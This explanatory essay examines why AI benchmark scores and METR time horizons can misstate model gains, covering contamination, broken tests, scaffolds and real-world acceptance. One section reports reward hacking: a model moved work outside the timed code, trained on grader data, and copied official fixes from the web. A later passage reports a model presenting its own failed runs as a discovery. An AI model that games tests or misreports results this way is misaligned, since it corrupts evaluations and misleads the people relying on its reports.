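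METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR called measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful" and declined to give an exact figure for any model above 16 hours.

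| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

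We can conclude very little from these figures about the size of Mythos Preview's gain. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled about every 131 days. At that pace, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would grow to about 16.5 in the two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a horizon of 16 hours would be on trend. But starting from Opus 4.5, the same trend reaches only about 11 hours by then, so 16 hours would be more than two months ahead. A true value of 30 or 40 hours, which the interval also allows, would be well ahead of the trend from either starting point.

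METR noted that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but it could no longer measure how far apart they were.

### How fast the horizon grows

METR trusts the long-run trend more than any single model's figure. In an essay for METR, one of the method's main authors admits to having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But estimates across models range from seconds to hours, so an error of that size barely changes the slope of the trend line.

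Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both models attempted the same tasks, and the same ones tended to be hard for both. The essay still warns against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The growth rate itself depends on the period and on the tasks. METR published doubling times for its old suite (1.0) and its new one (1.1):

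| Suite | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 1.0 | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 1.0 | 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| 1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

For models released since 2024, the change of suite raised the estimated growth in time horizons from 10-fold a year to 17-fold. METR used slightly different sets of models for the two suites, but it attributes the faster trend to changes in the models' estimated time horizons. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. GPT-5's rose by 55%, equivalent to almost three months of progress if time horizons double every 131 days, although the model itself had not changed. Comparing time horizons from different suites is therefore as unreliable as comparing scores from different versions of Artificial Analysis's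 index.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting the failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

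A mistake that makes every task look twice as long doesn't change the trend, because it doubles every model's horizon and leaves the ratios between models and the doubling time the same. A mistake that affects only the long tasks is more serious, since it would change the newest models' horizons but not the older ones'. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such a mistake by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. The METR essay reports a similar worry from the author's colleague Tom Cunningham, that wrong guesses about the long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

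Even if the human times were perfect, equal multiples of task length would not be equal gains. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with log₂(t), but Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for models than shorter ones, so a small improvement can carry a model from one end of that range to the other. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

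Outside that stretch, the relation is close to the straight line METR assumed. The leading models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards have horizons of about an hour or more, so a doubling of the horizon is a more consistent unit for them than it was for GPT-4 and its immediate successors.

### The update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), focusing on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The researchers added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

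On tasks with a checkable answer, the exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. If the old and new suites are comparable, models reached the top of that range a month before the year ended.

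The working-week figure is uncertain, however, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates of how long people would need. Any error in those estimates carries over into the time horizon.

METR also gave models work that requires judgement and provides no quick feedback. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the same task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both verdicts can be right only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. Together, they show that the models have improved but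 people still do this work better.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tasks on which it tested Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026).

One likely reason for the difference is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training reinforces the behaviour that leads to success. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether it has. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI evaluations, said he was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's move towards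 them.

The full title of the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing several experts on a week-long task is expensive, so METR relies on estimates, and it can build only a limited number of tasks that long. Scoring is also difficult when a task has no marking rule. A program can test code, but METR's own researchers had to read and score the proposed evaluations. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has only a few of them, and Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish.

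The update therefore lets METR put a number on the rate of progress on checkable work. But for judgement, METR can say only that models have gone from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, which is too imprecise to predict when they will match experts.

### Clean tasks and people new to the work

METR chooses tasks that are self-contained and well specified, so that people and models start on equal terms. Most jobs are messier, involving other people, unstated requirements and results that no program can score. METR found in its original study that models did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, it found that models succeeded substantially less often when people judged the whole result than when automated tests did the scoring.

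The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, so someone who has worked on the same code for years would often be much faster. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work.

The suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, so a new model may bring similar proportional gains in several fields even if their horizons differ greatly.

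How long a task takes people does not always predict how hard it is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and how often a model succeeded. Pay should be a decent proxy for hours of work, and the METR essay does not explain the result.

These limits matter less for comparing two models than for deciding what either can do. If an experienced employee would take a third of the measured time on every task, every horizon shrinks to a third, and the ratio between the two models' horizons stays the same. The comparison is misleading only if developers improve their models more on clean, checkable tasks than on other work. The essay gives a reason to expect this. Developers can train on anything a computer can grade, which makes it hard for METR to build gradable tasks that do not overstate real-world performance.

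Very long horizons are also hard to define. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as repairing a complex system where each fix reveals the next fault. But people who spend months on a project normally talk to managers and colleagues, and METR's suite had no tasks that involved talking to a person. The current definition leaves unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could run a three-year project alone or only with regular guidance.

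### Is 50% too low a bar?

Critics object that a 50% horizon is little help in judging what people can hand over to a model, since few employers would keep an assistant who failed at half of what they asked. The METR essay concedes that when failures are harmful or hard to notice, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. It adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and a person will take longer to fix each failure.

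METR also publishes 80% horizons, but they are not fully independent evidence, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers to fit a model's results on both easy and hard tasks. If a model solves more of the very long tasks but no more of the short ones, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved.

Measuring a 99% horizon would require a different kind of benchmark. The essay estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each level of length, more than the entire early-2026 suite contains. A model that succeeds 99% of the time fails only about three of 300 tasks, and with fewer tasks the number of failures would depend mostly on luck. The benchmark would also need far fewer than 1% of its tasks to be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to estimate every model's 99%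 horizon as zero.

Extending the curve instead can give an unreliable estimate of the 99% horizon. In the earlier example, where doubling the length halves the odds, a 99% chance requires odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes. That is within the two-to-30-minute range where Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's length for people has little to do with its difficulty for AI.

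METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. If they do, the 50% horizon would overstate what a model can do reliably, but not how much it has improved on an older model. The argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because both horizons come from the same curve and so were likely to move together.

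Data from actual work give more reason for doubt. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. Faisal puts the resulting 80% horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. In Naam's comparison, horizons extrapolated from the same models' ECI scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

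Some of that gap may arise because employees who know their projects finish in minutes what a newcomer might need hours for. A constant gap also wouldn't affect comparisons between models. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That covers only four months at one company, but if the pattern lasts, time horizons overstate both how much real work each new model can do and how much it improves on its predecessors.

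## Why a higher score can misstate the gain

The ECI and METR's time horizons both start from results on individual tasks, so they inherit any errors in those results. Some errors make a new model look better than it is, and others hide part of its improvement. When judging a release, it matters most whether an error affects the new model more than the old one.

### Memorised answers

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects that also contain the official fixes, so a model may have seen both in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much this can raise scores. It compares copies of a small model on six benchmarks. A copy trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%, while one trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks averaged 53.3%. A third copy reached 61.2%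 without seeing the benchmarks, but it was trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

Testers can detect contamination by trying to make a model recite the answers. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to try to elicit details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced official fixes or exact details of some problems. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of the software.

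Recitation proves that a model has seen a problem, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained as a result. To estimate that number, Anthropic rescored its models without the suspicious problems, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared every solution with the official one and estimated the probability that it was memorised. Identical code counted as evidence if other code would have worked equally well, and so did comments with the same unusual wording. Anthropic told this Claude model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any attempt by any of the tested models looked memorised, Anthropic removed that problem for all of them.

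At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench tests. Mythos Preview had originally led Opus 4.6 by 13.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 9.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. These leads shrank by at most 3.5 points, so most of each lead remained. Stricter and looser settings also left a substantial lead.

Memorisation may still have helped the new model more than the old one. When Anthropic put the flagged problems back, the older models' scores fell and Mythos Preview's stayed about the same, as one would expect if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder ones. The filter can also miss cases where a model has memorised the idea behind a fix but writes different code. The 3.5 points are therefore an estimate of the inflation, which could be larger.

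Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test of questions about scientific charts, in its training data. It changed 100 items so that a remembered answer would be wrong, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the changed items than on the originals, so memory probably contributed little. But models from OpenAI and Google also scored higher, which suggests that the changed items were slightly easier, and this could hide a small effect of memory. Anthropic also found many images from another test, MMMU-Pro, in its training data. It left that test out because it could not write equivalent variants for most of those questions.

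Training that includes a lot of practice on similar tasks can also raise a model's score, even if it reveals none of the test's answers. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on two related mathematics tests, but the rankings agreed much more closely after each model had extra training on the task being tested. Giving models equal practice before comparing them can therefore partly correct the problem, but outsiders can rarely retrain a company's model.

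### Faulty and saturated tests

OpenAI also looked for faults in SWE-bench Verified. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Many of the tests checked for details that were not in the problem description. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution with a different function name failed.

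The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems only. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of them. It could have done so by correctly guessing what the project's programmers had in mind or by remembering their solution, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

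OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It now wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for AI models and advises companies to examine SWE-Bench Pro results carefully.

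These faults can make scores too low or too high, because tests that require unstated details fail correct work and tests that check too little pass incomplete work. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the AI agents named it in only 4.1%.

Repairing a benchmark is possible but laborious. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. One repaired task had asked for the name of an application, and models answered "Sample.app" where the test expected "Sample". After the team added an instruction to leave off ".app", all five systems compared solved the task. A second engineer checked that each revised description contained enough information by solving the task from the text alone.

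Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired benchmark, failing four tasks. The repairs made the scores more trustworthy but left almost no room for a better model to score higher. GPT-6 Astra, at 96.9%, appears only slightly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 94.9%. Yet Astra solved 46 of the 51 hardest tasks and Gemini solved 30, while they tied on the other 591. The researchers chose the hard tasks partly because several models had failed them. Even these tasks do not distinguish between the top four systems.

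Strong models also expose faults in a test that weaker models never reach. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which models use the code from scientific papers to reproduce the papers' results. It found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts to the answer among the test's 45 tasks. Most of these had not mattered before because earlier models did not get far enough in the tasks.

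### Getting more out of a saturated test

When two models answer every question correctly, how they reached their answers may still show which is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and several European institutes, tests this idea on past model releases.

The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. They treated a question as saturated if the three best models from one half-year all answered it correctly. A language model judge then compared pairs of transcripts from those models and the next half-year's models for signs of greater capability. The transcripts covered only correct answers to saturated questions. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well each new model would do on the harder questions, which the judge had not seen.

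Across 16 new models and four fields, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline without transcripts. On the capability scale, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. That improvement is large, but the baseline was weak because it gave every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to assuming no progress. A forecast from the past trend would be harder to beat. Neither scoring transcripts one at a time nor using simple features such as their length reliably beat the baseline.

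Pairwise judging worked best in programming and cybersecurity. Its advantage in mathematics and science was not statistically significant. When the judge could not see the models' reasoning, its error in programming rose from 0.18 to 0.62. This is a drawback because companies often keep that reasoning private. Even so, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on programming.

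The method failed badly for the first reasoning models of early 2025, underestimating their mathematical capability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, because the judge had only older models of a different kind to compare them with. It could therefore hide a large gain from a new training method. For now, transcripts can only supplement new, harder tests.

### An old model in a better scaffold

One of Anthropic's research tasks asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out a heavy calculation. The score is the best speed-up the model achieves. Anthropic published these results:

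| Model | Scaffold | Best speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427-fold |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399-fold |

Mythos Preview's speed-up was twice that of Opus 4.6 when both used the standard scaffold, but Opus 4.6 with the experimental scaffold did slightly better than Mythos Preview with the standard one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours, so the change of scaffold alone took Opus 4.6 from below the eight-hour mark to above the 40-hour mark.

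This result means that Opus 4.6 could do much more than its score in the standard scaffold suggested, so the twofold gain partly reflects poor elicitation. It does not make Opus 4.6 the better model, because the table has no result for Mythos Preview in the experimental scaffold. A best score also depends on luck, which may be why Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on all five other tasks in the table, so the evidence for an overall gain does not depend on the kernel task.

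Using one scaffold for both models is fairer, but the gain can still depend on which scaffold the tester picks. Nadgir and colleagues ran two Claude generations on a corrected, 39-task version of their benchmark:

| Scaffold | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 32 | 39 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 35 | 36 | 1 |
| OpenCode | 32 | 32 | 0 |

A tester would report a big improvement using only CORE-Agent but none using only OpenCode. The reasoning settings differed in Claude Code and OpenCode, which may explain part of the contrast. A difference of one task is meaningless on a test this small. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 51% in CORE-Agent, so a scaffold that suits one company's model can badly understate how capable another company's model is.

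Time limits can hide gains too, especially for models that reason at length. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Mythos Preview scored 82%. Anthropic then corrected some faulty tasks and raised the time limit to four hours, about four times the original. Mythos Preview's score rose to 92.1%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, so Mythos Preview's lead grew from about 14 points to about 17. OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.4, which used a specialised scaffold, was 75.1%. Measured against that result, Mythos Preview's lead under the original limits was only about seven points. Even testers who try several scaffolds and budgets can't be sure they have found the best ones for either model.

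### Cheating on the test

A model can also raise its score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic found two new forms of reward hacking when it gave Mythos Preview a set of research tasks. In a task to speed up the training of a language model, Mythos Preview moved the calculation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In another, it found the data that the grader used to score forecasts and trained its forecasting model on that data.

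Anthropic's software checks every transcript for cheating and technical faults. Anthropic excluded runs with these problems from the final scores, and people checked all the highest-scoring runs. Excluding detected cheating keeps it from inflating the gain, but is more generous than counting those runs as failures. If a model cheats in two runs out of ten and does well in the other eight, its average after exclusions shows how well it works when it doesn't cheat, but someone who relies on it for real work would get a usable result only eight times in ten.

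On tests built from public software projects, models most often cheat by looking up the official fix. Jain studied this in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* for Cursor, a company that sells programming software and has its own model, Composer 2.5. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known answer in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history. When Jain's team removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop was much smaller than the share of answers Opus had looked up, so it could apparently solve most of those problems without help. Composer 2.5's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

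Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions. But according to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve found that both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had read the answer in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed. Both findings could be true if Opus 4.6 mostly copied answers to problems it could have solved anyway. Different prompts may also explain part of the difference, because Jain saw more cheating when the prompt told models to keep working without stopping.

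Testers can prevent much of this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that Epoch AI runs the test without network access and deletes any project history from after the problem arose. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three other tests in the current version of its coding index. However, programmers use the web in their daily work, so a test without web access leaves out part of what makes a model useful to them.

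### What a developer chooses to publish

Developers run many tests and choose which results to announce. Suppose two models are equally capable, and the difference between their scores on each of 20 benchmarks varies only by chance, with a standard deviation of two points. If the developer publishes only the five benchmarks on which the new model did best, it will appear to lead by an average of 2.4 points. Selecting results this way can show a small gain where there is none, but chance could not plausibly produce leads of 13 or 24 points.

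Developers often have good reasons for leaving out a benchmark. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro because of contamination, even though the result might have made its model look better. It also stopped reporting research tasks with a fixed maximum score because they no longer separated recent models. Dropping saturated tests is sensible, but the remaining tasks are ones where large gains are still possible. A reader who sees only those tasks may think the new model has improved on everything.

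Changing tests also makes rivals harder to compare. Anthropic's table has no score for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified because OpenAI no longer reported that test. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, 2026, just as it was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI gave the best score on the test as 80.3%, which was the score of Anthropic's Fable 5. The case against the test was sound, though a sceptic might suspect the timing. Scale AI, which had developed SWE-Bench Pro, later helped to repair or remove two thirds of its tasks.

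The best protection is an independent tester such as Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on every model. Stanford HAI notes that some models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. A developer that drops a benchmark can publish the new model's score on that benchmark one last time and explain the decision alongside it.

### When the errors cancel

Defenders of benchmarks can argue that a test's flaws should largely cancel when the old and new models both take it. This argument works best for faulty tasks that neither model can pass. Suppose that 30% of a benchmark is impossible and that two models solve 60% and 80% of the rest. Their scores will be 42% and 56%. The scores rank the models correctly, and the new model still solves a third more tasks, but the gain shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. Anyone who knows the share of impossible tasks can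 correct for this.

Faulty tasks don't cancel out if the newer model passes them because it has memorized the answers. Newer models usually have more recent training data, which may contain more discussion of a benchmark and more copies of its solutions. It is safer to compare two models trained on much the same data at about the same time.

Cheating can cancel between one pair of models and not between another. Jain published scores on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without access to the web and project history. All four models used their highest effort setting:

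| Model | Open test | Sealed test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |

The two GPT models' scores fell by nearly the same amount when Jain's team sealed the test, so the difference between them hardly changed. But the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 fell from 14.8 points to 6.0. More than half of the apparent improvement came from access to the answers, even though both models had run in the same open set-up.

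Errors cancel when they affect both models equally. Testers have to check this for each pair of models, which they can do by removing the suspected source of error and rerunning both. If the gain hardly changes, as with Anthropic's memorisation filter, that error explains little of it. Once both models score close to a shared ceiling, however, comparing their scores can't show how much better the new one is.

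## From passing tests to doing useful work

Testers can remove leaked answers and faulty tasks from a benchmark without making it any more like a job. A model can fix a program so that it passes every automated test, but with code that a colleague would send back. A benchmark can overstate how useful every model is and still correctly measure the improvement between them, so cases like this don't prove that a new model's improvement is an illusion, though people often cite them as proof.

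Suppose an old model passes 40% of a benchmark's tasks and a new one passes 60%, so the score has grown by half. People then check how much of the passing work they could actually use:

| Usable share of the passing work | Useful work, old model | Useful work, new model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half for both models | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Half for the old, a third for the new | 20% | 20% | None |
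| Half for the old, two thirds for the new | 20% | 40% | 100% |

The benchmark overstates both models in every row, which is a gap in level. The comparison is still accurate in the first row, because useful work and the benchmark score both grew by half. In the other two rows, the usable share changed between the models, so there is also a gap in gain. In the second row, the benchmark shows an improvement that users would not notice, and in the third it shows only half of the real improvement.

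Counting in percentage points can lead to a different conclusion. In the first row, the score rose by 20 points and useful work by only 10, so by this count the benchmark exaggerated the gain. In the third row, the gap has not changed, because the score is 20 points too high for both models. Anyone who claims that benchmarks are becoming less representative of real work should say which way they are counting.

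### Would the project accept the code?

The programmers who maintain an open-source software project decide which proposed changes, or patches, to accept. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests instead. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers to review 296 patches and decide which they would accept. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed them, to see whether the tests had rejected good work.

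Maintainers disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own past decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them. METR scored that rate as 100%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, but they may have recognised some of the human ones because those were already part of their projects.

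After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their score on the automated tests. METR's figures imply an average test score of about 58% and an average adjusted acceptance rate of about 33%. The standard error, which shows how far chance typically moves an estimate, was 2.7 points. The gap was nine times that, too large to be due to chance, and METR found a similar gap in all three projects.

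The gap also survived a gentler standard. METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, a mark that about 85% of the human patches reached, and the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores. Nor had the tests rejected much good work. The 31 failing patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one. (OpenAI's audit found far more unfair tests, but it looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing.)

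METR made the review resemble the maintainers' ordinary work as closely as it could, with two exceptions. The projects' usual automatic checks don't run on old versions of the code, so the maintainers had to work without them. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favours the models. A good patch normally includes tests, but nobody had asked the models to write any.

METR's results show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't guarantee that a model can deal with 60% of a project's problems. But METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, since better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints about style. Nor does it claim to have compared models with people on equal terms, because each model had one attempt, while programmers usually revise a patch after feedback. It also doesn't say that people should stop using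 benchmarks to compare models.

### Did acceptance improve more slowly?

METR's other finding, about the gain, is much weaker. The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval therefore runs from acceptance rising about one point a year faster to 20 points a year slower. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The direction also varied by project. Acceptance improved 21.4 points a year more slowly than test scores at Sphinx and 12.1 points a year faster at scikit-learn.

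The average gap is a solid finding and the trend is not, even though both come from the same reviews. Every reviewed patch helps to estimate the average gap, but the trend depends on how only five models line up by release date, so one unusual model can tilt the line. GPT-5 was unusual because it passed the tests on 61 problems, one more than Claude Opus 4, but its code was of substantially lower quality than that of the Anthropic models. Leaving GPT-5 out more than halves the estimated trend. METR's standard errors also don't account for the choice of models, so they understate the uncertainty.

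Even if the 9.6-point difference is real, it would not show that the benchmark exaggerated proportional progress. From METR's published results with and without the adjustment for human patches, we can calculate that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Relative to their averages of 58% and 33%, those are increases of roughly 49% and 55% a year. This resembles the first row of the earlier table, in which people reject a steady share of whatever passes.

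Improvement from one model to the next was less regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and Opus 4 on 60, yet the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Opus 4's solutions to many of the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed worked but were badly written. Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, only three more than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in the quality of its code. A buyer who relied on the benchmark would have overestimated the first upgrade and underestimated the second.

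The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so these results may not hold for the models of 2026.

### Testing models on a company's own work

Code review is only one kind of real work, and one where maintainers mostly agree on what good code looks like. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from many occupations, and GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that the economic effects of AI nevertheless remained small, and attributes this mismatch partly to how people build benchmarks. To run automatically and often, a test has to consist of clean tasks with a definite end.

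Anson Ho, who wrote that article, instead tried a less rigorous test, giving AI tools three of his own tasks. Claude Code built a working copy of the web page for an economic model with more than 40 settings, but many of the copy's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article and revised it twice in response to about 40 comments, but Ho would still rather have started over. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in AI agent, copied an article's text to a publishing site and then invented the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of being able to do each task by the end of 2026.

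Epoch AI has since turned the idea into a regular test. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

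Epoch AI marked the results by hand against a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee. A model that meets all of them can take over the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. They stress that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements. In a trial experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Noticing that mistake takes more judgement than writing the code, and an employee who missed it would have spoiled the whole result.

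The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, though open-weight models struggled even with that. When Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style and had to design a graphic, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had handed it in.

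Mantell and Stewart give GPT-6 Astra 169 points on the October version of the ECI and Fable 5.1 166, a lead worth about two and a half months of progress at the trend rate. But these two leading models tied on Epoch AI's own work. Eleven tasks are too few to prove that the index was wrong, and the lead was within the index's usual margin of error. Still, an employer choosing between the two had little reason to care about the three points.

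In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong reports that, again, none of them met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

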